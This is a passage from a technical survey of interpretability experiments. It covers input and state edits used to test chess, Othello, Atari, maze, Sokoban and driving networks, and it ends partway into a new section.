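Cruz made these differences easier to see by labelling each puzzle with the target squares of its moves, numbered in order of first use. The knight puzzle is 112, because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In a 123 puzzle, all three squares are different, and in a 122 puzzle, the opponent moves to a new square and the player captures there. L12H12 was the most important head for 112 puzzles, especially those that end in checkmate. No head had a strong effect in 122 or 123 puzzles. Someone who started with a different mixture of puzzles might have singled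 out a different head or none.

The edits narrow the set of puzzles further. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, repeated the procedure on 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and found an edit that passed the filters for 20,670 of them. They then excluded puzzles in which the squares they wanted to compare overlapped, for instance because the edit fell on the target square of a later move, which left 12,080, about half the original number. The exclusion is sensible because an overlap would mix the effect of the edit with that of the future move, but it rules out changing the square where a line ends, which is the most direct way to spoil the line.

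None of this makes the finding wrong for the puzzles that remain. Jenner and colleagues claim only that look-ahead occurs in some positions, and a narrow sample is enough to support that. But we can't tell from this sample how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game, where many good moves need no calculation.

### A position without a past

Leela normally receives the current position and the seven before it, but an edited position has no such history. If the edit adds a pawn on h6 or makes a bishop jump across the board, no legal move connects the new position to the previous one.

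Jenner and colleagues tried leaving the history blank, repeating the current position, and constructing a legal but meaningless history. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they couldn't identify. Giving the two positions in a pair different histories was therefore risky.

They solved this by fine-tuning Leela until it behaved the same with or without a history, and they used only this version, with no history, in every experiment. It solved puzzles and played as well as the original, but this meant they were studying a slightly different network. Their evidence that the mechanism survived is anecdotal. Some attention heads they had already interpreted still seemed to do the same job.

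Sandmann and colleagues kept the original network. Lichess takes its puzzles from real games, so they could download each game and replay it up to the puzzle. For the edited position, they reused the history of the base position and changed only the current board. The last two boards of the edited input therefore don't fit together, and Leela might respond to that mismatch instead of to the piece.

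To check, they repeated the edits and the patching in two other ways. In one, they filled every history slot with the current board for both the base and edited positions, so that both inputs had equally artificial histories with no sudden jump. In the other, they used the fine-tuned network from the earlier study. Both checks gave the same overall pattern. The three approaches have different weaknesses, so their agreement is better evidence than any one result alone. It also supports the earlier assumption that fine-tuning left the mechanism intact.

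### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz used the same kind of edit to see how far ahead the network's information reaches. In puzzles of five and seven moves, he patched the target squares of the player's later moves. The fifth move's square often mattered, with a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, a moderate one in 11234 and a barely visible one in 11233. A future move mattered most when it followed a capture on the square where the player had just moved, as the rook move to h4 does. The third move showed the same ordering, which suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths.

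At the seventh move, which is the player's fourth, the effect was small but still detectable in most groups of puzzles. A probe for that move's target square did only slightly better on Leela than on an untrained network. Cruz concludes that seven moves is near the limit.

To find out whether the network handles more than one line at a time, he needed puzzles in which it was undecided. Leela had to give each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, and the next two moves in each line at least 70%. One line had to be the correct solution, and it couldn't end in checkmate, because the network seems to treat checkmates differently. The two first moves had to have different target squares, as did the two third moves. The edit also had to be suitable for both lines, since one that spoiled only the main line would be of little use for studying the alternative. Just over 600 of about four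 million puzzles met all the conditions.

Patching the target square of the alternative's first move made the main move more likely, and vice versa. This result is almost automatic, because when two moves share nearly all the probability, lowering one must raise the other. For example, if one move drops from 50% to 40%, the only other move rises from 50% to 60%.

Patching the target square of the alternative's *third* move is more informative. This also often raised the log odds of the main line's first move, although nothing in the output depends directly on that square. The network therefore seems to hold information about how both lines continue. The effects were smaller than in ordinary puzzles, and each group in the charts contained between 36 and 111 puzzles. In at least half of the puzzles, one of the two moves was already noticeably more likely than the other, so these were not pure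 ties.

### Puzzles solved and then forgotten

All these experiments used puzzles in which Leela gave the right move a substantial probability, and most used only puzzles that it solved. Sandmann and colleagues studied failures. For each layer, they removed the contributions of all later layers and passed the result through the usual output stage to see which move the network would choose. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first at some middle or late layer but not in the final output. They call these *forgotten puzzles*.

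Nearly the same difficulty filters as before left 8,648 puzzles. Leela also had to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves once the earlier moves had been played, which shows that it could follow the winning line.

The original procedure for choosing edits required the right move's probability to fall below 10%. That requirement is meaningless for forgotten puzzles, where the probability may already be below 10%. Sandmann and colleagues instead required the move's log odds to fall by at least 1. They also required the edit to make the position worse, whereas the original filter only excluded edits that made it much better. Suitable edits existed for 86% of the forgotten puzzles, almost the same share as for solved ones.

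Patching gave the familiar pattern, with somewhat smaller effects. The third move's target square mattered in the middle and late layers, after which the first move's target square mattered more. In 85.9% of the testable puzzles, patching the third move's target square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares. Because the network never chose the right move, only a graded measure such as the log odds could detect these effects.

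Look-ahead can be present in a puzzle without the temporary solution depending on it. A test of this dependence used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the right move ranked first just before the final layer. Cutting L12H12's one weight between the two target squares removed the right move from first place in 29.9% of the puzzles, compared with 9.8% when the head's other weights were cut. Also cutting the corresponding weight in another head, L13H3, raised the figure to 44.4%, so L13H3 is a partial backup for L12H12.

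The network seems to override the solution mostly at the very end of its computation. In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the final layer's attention step, so only that layer's feed-forward step, which processes each square separately, could have displaced it. The rejected moves were mostly checks and captures, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead.

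Sandmann and colleagues suspected that Leela had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they used hand-written scoring terms from an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, such as one for threats against the player. They calculated which direction in the activations would make Leela's chosen moves reduce those threats more, then pushed the next-to-last layer's activations the opposite way, a method known as *steering*. Leela then solved 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously missed and failed 129 that it had previously solved. When they used separate puzzles to choose the strength of the push, the overall solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%. Random directions helped much less.

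The high recovery rate doesn't show that steering only uncovers solutions the network had already found. With the same push, the network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that it had not solved at any layer without it. A general shift towards aggressive moves would have this effect, because the answers to puzzles are so often aggressive. The push was also half as long as an average activation, which is large enough to take the network outside its normal range. The steering results therefore support the idea that caution contributes to the override, but the layer-by-layer results are better evidence that the network had already found the right move.

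The final layer improves the network's play overall. When the team had versions of the network that stopped at different layers play one another, the complete network reached a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 for the version without the last layer. A preference for safe moves may therefore be right in most games, even though it fails on positions that call for a sacrifice.

Forgotten puzzles are a reason for caution when using contrast pairs to infer how a network decides from a mechanism inside it. A pair can correctly locate information about the winning line, and patching can confirm that this information affects the move's log odds, even when something else in the network determines which move is chosen.

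### Unreachable boards in Othello

Leela receives the board directly, so an experimenter can give it a position that no game could reach. This isn't possible with a network that receives only a list of moves, because every list of legal moves leads to a reachable board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained such a network to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own.

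The researchers edited the network's internal record of the board instead of the input. They first trained probes to read the contents of each square from the activations. Then they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from black to white, and let the network finish its computation. If the network uses this record, the moves it predicts should be legal on the altered board.

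They ran the test on two sets of altered boards, one containing positions reachable through legal play and the other containing unreachable positions. For each board, they counted the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. Without the intervention, both sets averaged between two and three errors per board. With it, both averaged well under one, and the average was no higher for the unreachable boards.

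So an edit can produce a board that no game could reach and still give a clear result. The rules of Othello define the legal moves for any arrangement of discs, and the network seems to have learned something close to those rules. The altered board also determines the full list of correct moves in advance, and an intervention that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce that list.

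This is mildly reassuring about Leela's edited positions, some of which may also be unreachable. But finding a legal move in Othello only requires applying a fixed rule, while judging the best move in chess also depends on experience of which positions tend to be good. A network gets that experience from positions that occurred in games, so it could apply the rules perfectly on an unreachable board and still misjudge the position.

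## Screen games and grid worlds: editing the simulator's state

A chess network receives the board itself, but an agent that plays an Atari game usually receives pictures. The game draws each picture from its *state*, a list of numbers that it keeps updating to record where the ball is, how fast it is moving, which bricks remain and so on. An experimenter can edit the input by changing these numbers and letting the game draw the picture, or by having a generative model draw a new one.

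Editing the simulator's state avoids most of the problems of editing photographs. If someone changes the ball's coordinates, the game draws the ball in its new place and fills the old one with background, without smudges or half-erased outlines. The agent can also play on from the new state, and every later frame will be consistent with the edit. But many games will also draw states that can't be reached through play, so an edit may produce one, as one-piece edits in chess can.

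### Pausing the game or overwriting its memory

*Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) reimplements three Atari games, Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, because the source code of the originals isn't public. A researcher can pause these versions at any point, export the state, modify it and resume play. The copies aren't exact, but agents trained with three standard algorithms ranked in roughly the same order on them as on the originals.

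In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out rows of bricks. Trained agents often clear a narrow column and send the ball through the gap to bounce along the ceiling, which destroys many bricks quickly. Many researchers had described this "tunnelling" as a learned strategy. To test this, Tosch and colleagues took each brick on the board in turn and removed the rest of its column, so that hitting the remaining brick would open a tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should go for that brick wherever it is. The agent cleared one central column very quickly, and an adjacent column and a few bricks at the upper left somewhat more slowly. The other bricks all took about the same time. The ball went to predictable places however the bricks were arranged.

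A state edit lasts only if the game's rules don't undo it. In the original Amidar, the enemies seem to follow fixed loops stored in a table, so if the experimenter moves an enemy next to the player, the enemy jumps back to its loop at the next step. Tosch and colleagues therefore gave the enemies new rules that depend on their current position, such as turning at random or chasing the player on sight. When the enemies started close to the player, the agent did surprisingly well, because it used the jump button to get past them. With jumping disabled, it died quickly under every rule except the original table. It had apparently learned the enemies' usual paths instead of how to avoid them.

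In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) kept the original games and overwrote cells of the console's memory during play. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, and setting them all to 0 turns every car black. Finding the right cell can take some care. Pong stores the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game recalculates cell 50 at every step, so only a change to cell 21 moves the paddle.

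### The lazy opponent in Pong

Because the opponent's paddle in Pong follows the ball, the two are nearly always at the same height, which creates the same dilemma as the tanks and the weather. An edit called LazyEnemy separates the paddle from the ball:

1. Compare the ball's horizontal position with its position one step earlier to see which way it is travelling.
2. If it is travelling towards the agent, overwrite cell 21 with the height the opponent's paddle had when it hit the ball. The paddle then stands still.
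3. If it is travelling towards the opponent, change nothing, so that the opponent can return the ball as usual.
4. Let the game draw the next frame, and pass it to the agent.

The opponent's paddle thus stops tracking the ball during exactly the period when the agent has to work out where the ball will arrive. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, on this and other edits:

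| Game and edit | Agent, original game | Agent, edited game | Agent trained on the edited game | People, original game | People, edited game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Freeway, cars all one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

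A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, and a game ends when one side reaches 21. The agent went from winning comfortably to losing badly, though it still did better than random play, which scored −20.1. The agent trained on the edited game scored 18.1, so the edit didn't make Pong harder to learn. The human scores add little because people lost heavily in both versions and some averages may come from only three players.

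A score doesn't show where the agent moved its paddle. An agent that follows the opponent should line up with the stationary paddle, whereas an agent disrupted by an unfamiliar scene could move anywhere. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that hiding the opponent also left Pong agents unable to catch the ball. The two edits look quite different on the screen but had the same effect, which makes it more likely that the agents depended on the opponent's paddle.

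The Kangaroo result needs a different explanation. The player is a mother kangaroo who climbs to her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. When the monkeys and coconuts were removed, people's scores rose fivefold and the agent's fell to zero. But an agent trained on the edited game also scored zero. Delfosse and colleagues explain that agents never received a reward for reaching the joey during training, and that punching monkeys also earns points. The edit took away the agent's usual source of points, so its failure isn't evidence that it had relied on a misleading cue. As with Amidar's missing enemies, an edit that makes a game easier for people can make it harder for an agent to learn.

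### Performance drops across games

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, extended the comparison to 17 games with about thirty variations, most meant to make the game simpler. Some variations stopped the cars in Freeway or the floating ice in Frostbite, and one shifted the shields in Space Invaders by one or three pixels. Every type of agent lost a significant part of its score. IMPALA, which has a more complex network than the other pixel-based agents, still averaged more than expert human players, but its performance fell by over half on 10 of the 15 games in the human comparison.

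Some of the agents receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels. Colour changes hardly affected them, but most did much worse when the gameplay changed, so unfamiliar pixels can't explain all the failures. The least affected type, SCoBots, chooses its actions with decision trees and lost about 20% overall.

For the human comparison, Blüml and colleagues recruited 128 people online (the paper also gives the number as 134). Each person practised one of the 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that constantly chase the player but awards more for each robbery. They fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation uses a different maze. Even there, people's scores dropped less than those of any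 of the deep agents.

Everyone played the original version first, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Blüml and colleagues suggest that tiredness contributed to the drop in Ms. Pac-Man, and people's scores did rise with a different maze in the smaller 2024 study. People also already know what cars, mazes and ladders are, while each agent had seen only one game. The comparison is good evidence that most of these edits don't make the games harder for people, but it can't show which feature each agent was using. Finding that feature requires an edit aimed at a single feature, like LazyEnemy.

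### Testing claims drawn from heatmaps

Researchers often infer what information a game-playing agent uses from a *saliency map*, a heatmap of the parts of the frame that most affect its output. Some methods make the map by blurring one small patch at a time and measuring how much the output changes. Others cover a whole object with the background colour, or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. In Pong, these maps highlight the ball and both paddles, which could easily suggest that the agent tracks the ball.

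Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers about game-playing agents. Forty proposed an explanation for the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. The team then used Toybox to test three such claims by changing the game's state. This produces an ordinary frame, whereas blurring a patch produces one that the game could never draw.

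They first examined a Breakout frame in which the tunnel through the bricks was highly salient, which suggested that the agent was aiming at it. If it was, the salient area should move with the tunnel. But the tunnel became less salient when they shifted the bricks to the left and more salient when they shifted them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well didn't restore the original pattern. The saliency map therefore depended on the tunnel's position, and the general claim that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels failed.

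In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with a random number every few steps, fixing it for the whole game, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. Performance fell by different amounts, mostly because the agent died early, yet the score stayed about as salient as before. The agent's behaviour seems to depend on the score, but the saliency maps couldn't show how, or which changes would do the most damage. According to the appendix of *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was at most 0.29 for any type of map, which accounts for about 8% of the variation. For blur-based maps, it was between −0.10 and −0.02.

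The last claim was that the agent had learned to attend to nearby enemies, because enemies in Amidar seemed more salient as they approached. In ordinary play, blur-based maps showed a weak correlation between an enemy's saliency and its distance (between −0.19 and −0.32 for the five enemies). When the team moved the enemies in the simulator, four of the five correlations became indistinguishable from zero and the fifth was only −0.13. Maps based on pixel sensitivity didn't respond to the moves at all, and maps made by covering whole objects showed almost no effect.

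These tests check whether the map changes with the state, so a failure is evidence against that interpretation of the map. The agent may still have the behaviour, because the map may not show it. Toybox's one-brick test is better evidence about tunnelling because it measured where the ball went. Atrey and colleagues also warn of "fat-hand" edits, which change more than the experimenter intended. For instance, moving an enemy closer to the player may also block an escape route.

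### Having a network draw the frame

Researchers need access to the game's internals and some idea of what to change in order to edit the state, whereas a generative model requires only recorded play and can generate candidate changes.

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, search inside a code based on the agent's own representation of the frame. First they train two networks on recorded play. An encoder compresses each frame into 16 numbers, and training pushes it to leave out anything that indicates the agent's action. A generator then redraws the frame from those 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities, so whatever in the picture relates to the action has to come from the probabilities. An edit has three steps:

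1. Take the 256 activations in the agent's second-to-last layer and convert them into a more regular code, z₀, in which small moves are less likely to produce nonsense.
2. Starting at z₀, search for a code z that minimizes ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − p(z)), where p(z) is the probability of the desired action. The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the desired action becomes more likely.
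3. Convert z back into activations, read off the new action probabilities, and give them to the generator with the original 16 numbers.

The last step is the weak point. The search finds a code that leads to the desired action, and the generator then turns the new probabilities into a picture, but the method doesn't check that the agent would choose that action if it saw the picture.

In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) include the agent's action more directly. They group recorded frames by the action the agent chose and train a network to translate frames from one group to another, much as other networks turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Training rewards the network for producing frames that look real, that a classifier assigns to the desired action, and that can be translated back to the original. To get varied frames, they made the agent act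 at random 20% of the time, then discarded the frames with random actions, removed duplicates and balanced the groups. Without this preparation, the flip rate for one agent fell from 59% to 45%.

The table shows how often the edited frame made the agent choose the desired action:

| Agent | Olson and colleagues' method | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, usual rewards | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 20% | 49% |
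| Pac-Man, rewarded for avoiding death by ghosts | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its own ship | 17% | 53% |

The Pac-Man agents have five actions and the Space Invaders agents have six, so a frame picked at random from equal-sized groups would give the desired action about 20% of the time in Pac-Man and 17% in Space Invaders. The older method did little better. Even with GANterfactual-RL, anyone building contrast pairs would have to run the agent on every edited frame and discard the many failures.

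The agents also receive four successive frames, which let them detect movement, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one. To test an edit, Huber and colleagues copied the new frame four times. The ghosts and bullets that usually move in the base input are therefore stationary in the edited one, so the pair differs in movement as well as in the edited feature. Editing the game's state avoids this, because the game can then run for a few steps and produce a consistent sequence of frames.

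### What people learn from generated frames

Olson and colleagues asked 30 people to rate Space Invaders frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Generated frames averaged 4.00, real frames 4.97, and frames from a simplified version of the generator 1.93. Some edits in other games were plainly wrong. For example, the generator drew two submarines in Seaquest, where the player controls one, although none of its training frames had more than one.

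In a second study, participants had to say which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent couldn't see its own ship, but it scored about as well as the normal one. After watching videos, 57% of one group chose correctly. After the same group also saw generated frames, 90% chose correctly and 60% could name the fault, which none of them had done after the videos alone. The generated frames for the faulty agent changed other objects but never moved the ship.

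A separate group saw real frames instead. For each base frame, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for the one closest in the agent's representation that led to a different action. The share of correct answers fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even with that many frames to choose from, the nearest one often differed from the base frame in many ways. For this task, a small edit with some visual faults was more useful than a real frame that changed too much.

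Huber and colleagues set a harder task, in which participants saw frames from the three Pac-Man agents and had to pick out the object that mattered most to each. People who saw only the original frames averaged 0.80 out of 3, those who also saw the older method's edits averaged 1.18, and those who saw GANterfactual-RL's averaged 1.65. The edits didn't help participants choose the right agent for a given goal, though, and some complained about visual faults. The team also excluded 7 of 30 people from the GANterfactual-RL group, mostly or entirely for not engaging properly with the task, but none from the group without edits. These exclusions may have raised the GANterfactual-RL group's average.

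### Channels that track the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) traces decisions inside a network that steers a mouse through simple grid mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earned the same reward. Placing the cheese elsewhere separates the two goals. In about 5,000 such mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71% of the time. In many of the others, it headed competently for the corner, so general confusion can't be the main reason it missed the cheese. It was more likely to go for the cheese when the cheese was close to the point where the routes to the two goals split.

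About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly corresponds to the layout of the maze. The team moved the cheese, watched which activations moved with it, and found 11 channels that track its position. They then patched these channels with activations from a different maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the mouse's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The same-place patch is a good control because it mixes two mazes in the same way without changing the cheese's position. The 11% may arise because the channels also carry other information, or because the mixing itself has a small effect.

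A pair of mazes with and without cheese gives another way to intervene. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations h at the mouse's starting position in both versions and subtracted the difference whenever the network chose a move:

h_patched = h − (h_with cheese − h_without cheese).

At the starting position, subtracting the difference gives exactly the activations of the maze without cheese, so the mouse must behave as if there were none. Elsewhere in the maze, this isn't guaranteed, but the subtraction still made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. Adding the difference had no effect, so it doesn't simply scale how strongly the mouse seeks cheese.

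The team could also send the mouse to a chosen place by raising a single activation in one of the 11 channels, number 55. To measure success, they took the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target and calculated their geometric mean:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

The measure is the geometric mean of the move probabilities along a path, so three moves with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 score about 0.71. Averaged over all the targets in 13 × 13 mazes, editing channel 55 gave 0.647, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695. This difference compounds with each move. Over a ten-move path, 0.647 per move gives a 1.3% chance of following the path exactly, while 0.695 gives 2.6%.

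Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's position. This comparison is possible only because the same change can be made in both the maze and the activations. Without it, researchers might have concluded from the success of the 11-channel edit that the search was complete. All the methods worked less well for targets far from the usual route to the top right corner.

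### Long and short routes in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory from one step to the next. Each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 grid. The team trained probes that used the numbers for a single square to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Other probes predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square. Across the whole board, the predictions usually formed connected routes, as a plan would.

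To find out whether the agent uses this information, Bush and colleagues designed levels with two ways to succeed, a short route and a longer one. In some levels the agent itself had a choice of paths, and in others it could push one box along either route. They made 25 levels of each type and turned each into eight by rotating and reflecting it. The agent normally takes the short route. The intervention has two parts:

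1. At every step, add the probe's direction for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route.
2. Add the direction for the desired move to the square where the long route begins, and stop once the agent has made that move.

The intervention counts as successful only if the agent solves the level by the long route. This is a stricter measure than the Atari scores, because an agent that the intervention merely confused would rarely finish. As a control, the team added random directions of similar size:

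| Layer | Agent's path | Agent's path, random control | Box's path | Box's path, random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random controls worked surprisingly often on average, and their results varied widely, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Some random directions must have diverted the agent in most levels, so one successful intervention would be weak evidence. The probes' directions worked far more consistently, and the gap is clearest for the box's path in the third layer.

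After the interventions, the probes also showed routes along the longer path, on squares the team hadn't edited. This suggests that the agent had formed a new plan and wasn't just avoiding each marked square.

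## Driving and robot policies: camera edits, history and feedback

A driving planner or a robot arm produces a continuous movement, so an edit can shift its output by any amount, from a few millimetres to a full stop, whereas a Sokoban agent either takes the short route or doesn't. Many driving and robot policies also receive a record of their recent motion, which doesn't change when the camera image is edited. Each action also changes what the camera records next, so two episodes that start with one small difference may soon have little in common.

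### Measuring a shift without a flip point

Almost any edit moves a planned path a little, so a shift is informative only when compared with other shifts. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) make two such comparisons in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They study driving models that write out their reasoning before planning a path, and measure the average distance between corresponding points on two paths. For example, if a car travelling at 6 m/s keeps its speed for five seconds on one path and brakes at 3 m/s² on the other, the paths end 24 metres apart and are about 10 metres apart on average.

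One comparison sets a floor. When the team changes the meaning of a model's written reasoning, it also makes a paraphrase that keeps the meaning, and subtracts the shift that the paraphrase causes:

Δ = d(changed meaning) − d(paraphrase).

The other comparison measures how far the path moves when all the camera images are blanked, which gives a scale for the effect of text edits. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the stated decision moved the path 0.64 metres more than a paraphrase did, while blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 metres, so the decision in the text had about a fifth of the effect of the images. In ORION, the same kind of rewrite moved the path no further than a paraphrase. Blank images are a crude reference because of missingness bias, but they allow comparisons between models that react to edits on very different scales.

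Camera edits also need a floor. A simple way to measure it would be to run the image through the editor with the instruction to change nothing, as in the composition test, and record how far the path moves.

### One edit from a closed list

Gagvani and colleagues automated the editing of driving scenes, including the change from a green light to a red one. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. An object detector lists the objects in the front-camera image and their positions.
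2. A model that handles both images and text looks at the scene and proposes at most one edit.
3. A program checks the proposal against a closed list: changing a light from green to red, red to green or yellow to green; adding or removing a traffic light, pedestrian or stop sign; or moving a stop sign. If nothing on the list fits, it skips the scene.
4. A diffusion model renders the edit.
5. The planner runs again on the edited image, with the same past motion and route instruction as before.

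The pipeline produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes. A green light turned red in 193 of them, a pedestrian appeared in 145, a red light turned green in 95, and a stop sign appeared in 46. The closed list allows averaging over many edits of the same kind. Step 2 keeps the edits plausible, for example by adding pedestrians only where there is a crosswalk, so the results don't cover pedestrians who cross elsewhere.

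The paper's main examples include the red light that stopped the car and an added stop sign that shortened the planned path. These are individual scenes, and the paper gives no figure for how often each edit had the expected effect. It also shows three failures. In one, the editor put a stop sign in an odd place, warped the scene and deleted some parked cars. In another, it put a pedestrian on the pavement, well away from the car's path. In the third, the new stop sign was clearly visible but shortened the path only slightly.

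In that third case, the edit may have worked. If the stop sign looks right but the planner hardly reacts, the weak reaction is a finding about the planner. Discarding such pairs would make the planner look more sensitive to stop signs than it is.

When the team amplified the features that respond to these edits, braking changed in the expected direction in 61% of cases. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time if both directions were equally common. The correlation between response and effect was 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

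Several things could explain such a weak link. A feature can respond to a red light without affecting the path, or it may affect the path only in combination with other features. The method may also hide some effects, because the team amplified each feature in the 64 scenes where it was already most active. If the feature responds to red lights, the car may already be stopping in those scenes and unable to brake much more.

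A feature's correlation with braking across unedited scenes better predicted the effect of amplifying it (a correlation of 0.43 over 270 features), although the direction matched in only 57% of cases. The feature that controlled braking most reliably belongs to a group that is most active during fast, straight driving, so someone looking only for features that respond to red lights could easily miss it.

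### A red light with the history of a green one

The planner's record of past motion consists of 16 measurements of position, velocity and acceleration, taken a quarter of a second apart. The network uses this record to choose accelerations and turning rates, which a fixed formula converts into a path that starts at the last recorded speed. The record therefore affects the path both through the network and through the starting speed in the formula, and patching activations can reveal only the first effect.

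To see how much the history matters inside the network, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with each of three route instructions and two histories, one of a car standing still and one of a car moving steadily at about 6 m/s. They then divided up the variation in the planner's features:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| route instruction | 26.1% |
| past motion | 24.0% |
| route and past motion in combination | 16.9% |
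| image | 14.3% |
| image in combination with the other two | 18.5% |

These shares depend on the values tested, since two very different histories produce more variation than two similar ones. But the last row shows that an image's effect on the network can depend on the history that comes with it.

This causes a problem for the traffic-light pair. The original image shows a green light, and the recorded motion comes from a car that had no reason to slow down. The edit turns the light red but leaves the motion unchanged. On a real road, the light would have been yellow first, usually for at least three seconds, which is most of the planner's four-second record. If the light is close, the edited input describes a car that approached a yellow light without braking.

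How strange the edited input is depends on the car's speed and its distance from the light. A car braking at 3 m/s² needs 6 metres to stop from 6 m/s and 37.5 metres from 15 m/s. At 6 m/s with the light 40 metres ahead, a car would not need to have slowed yet, so the edited input is quite ordinary, but with the light 5 metres ahead, the same car would be about to run it.

The mismatch matters most when the edit has no effect. If the planner stops, the red light has outweighed a history that favours driving on. If it drives on, it may still be using the colour of the light but giving more weight to the history. The mismatch can also mislead a search for features, since a feature that changes after the edit might be responding to the conflict between the light and the speed rather than to the red light.

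The combinations of light and history differ in how natural they are:

| Past motion | Green light ahead | Red light ahead |
|---|---|---|
| steady speed | ordinary | strange if the light is close |
| slowing down | possible, for example behind other traffic | ordinary |
| standing still | ordinary if the light has just changed | ordinary |

A car waiting at a light makes the cleanest pair. Its history is the same just before and just after the light turns green, so both inputs are ordinary. Red-to-green edits on stationary cars are therefore easier to interpret than the more numerous green-to-red ones. For a moving car, one could run both images with a steady history and then with a slowing one. A feature that responds to the light under both histories is unlikely to be responding to a conflict between image and history.

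Other edits vary in the same way. A pedestrian can step into the road suddenly, so steady motion up to that moment is normal. But a car close to a stop sign should already have slowed down, because the sign was there as the car approached.

### Removing an object from every frame

Gagvani and colleagues' planner uses a single image. Many driving models take several frames from several cameras, and removing a pedestrian from only one frame would make the input inconsistent.

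Manalu and colleagues removed the object that a model cited in its reasoning to explain its action. They outlined the object in the first frame where it appeared and used a video model to track it through the later frames. They repeated this for each camera that showed the object and corrected the outlines by hand. The 157 objects for Alpamayo-1.5 needed 1,332 outlines, an average of about 8.5 each.

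To choose a removal method, they had five people rate the results of three methods from 1 to 5. The raters first judged the edited image by itself and then compared it with the original:

| Question | DiffuEraser | RORem | ObjectClear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the edited image look real? | 3.19 | 3.40 | 4.45 |
| Is the object gone and the gap filled well? | 3.24 | 3.65 | 4.64 |
| Are its shadow, reflections and glare gone? | 3.21 | 3.44 | 4.67 |
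| Is the rest of the image unchanged? | 3.96 | 4.12 | 4.70 |

ObjectClear ranked first on every question, probably because it can edit beyond the outline to remove shadows and reflections. DiffuEraser ranked last, although it is the only one of the three designed for video. The questions didn't cover consistency between frames, which is the main advantage of a video method. ObjectClear edits each image separately, so its fillings could flicker from frame to frame.

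The team also checked the final images and excluded a scene if the object was still visible, if the edit had left a large flaw, or if other traces of the object remained, such as the red glow of a removed car's tail lights.

When the models ran on the edited images, their written reasoning no longer mentioned the removed object, but the planned path didn't always change to match. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 gave a different explanation but planned about the same path. The recorded motion may contribute to this, since the team left it unchanged. If the car was slowing for a pedestrian, the recording still shows it slowing after the pedestrian is removed from every image.

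### How often edits fail

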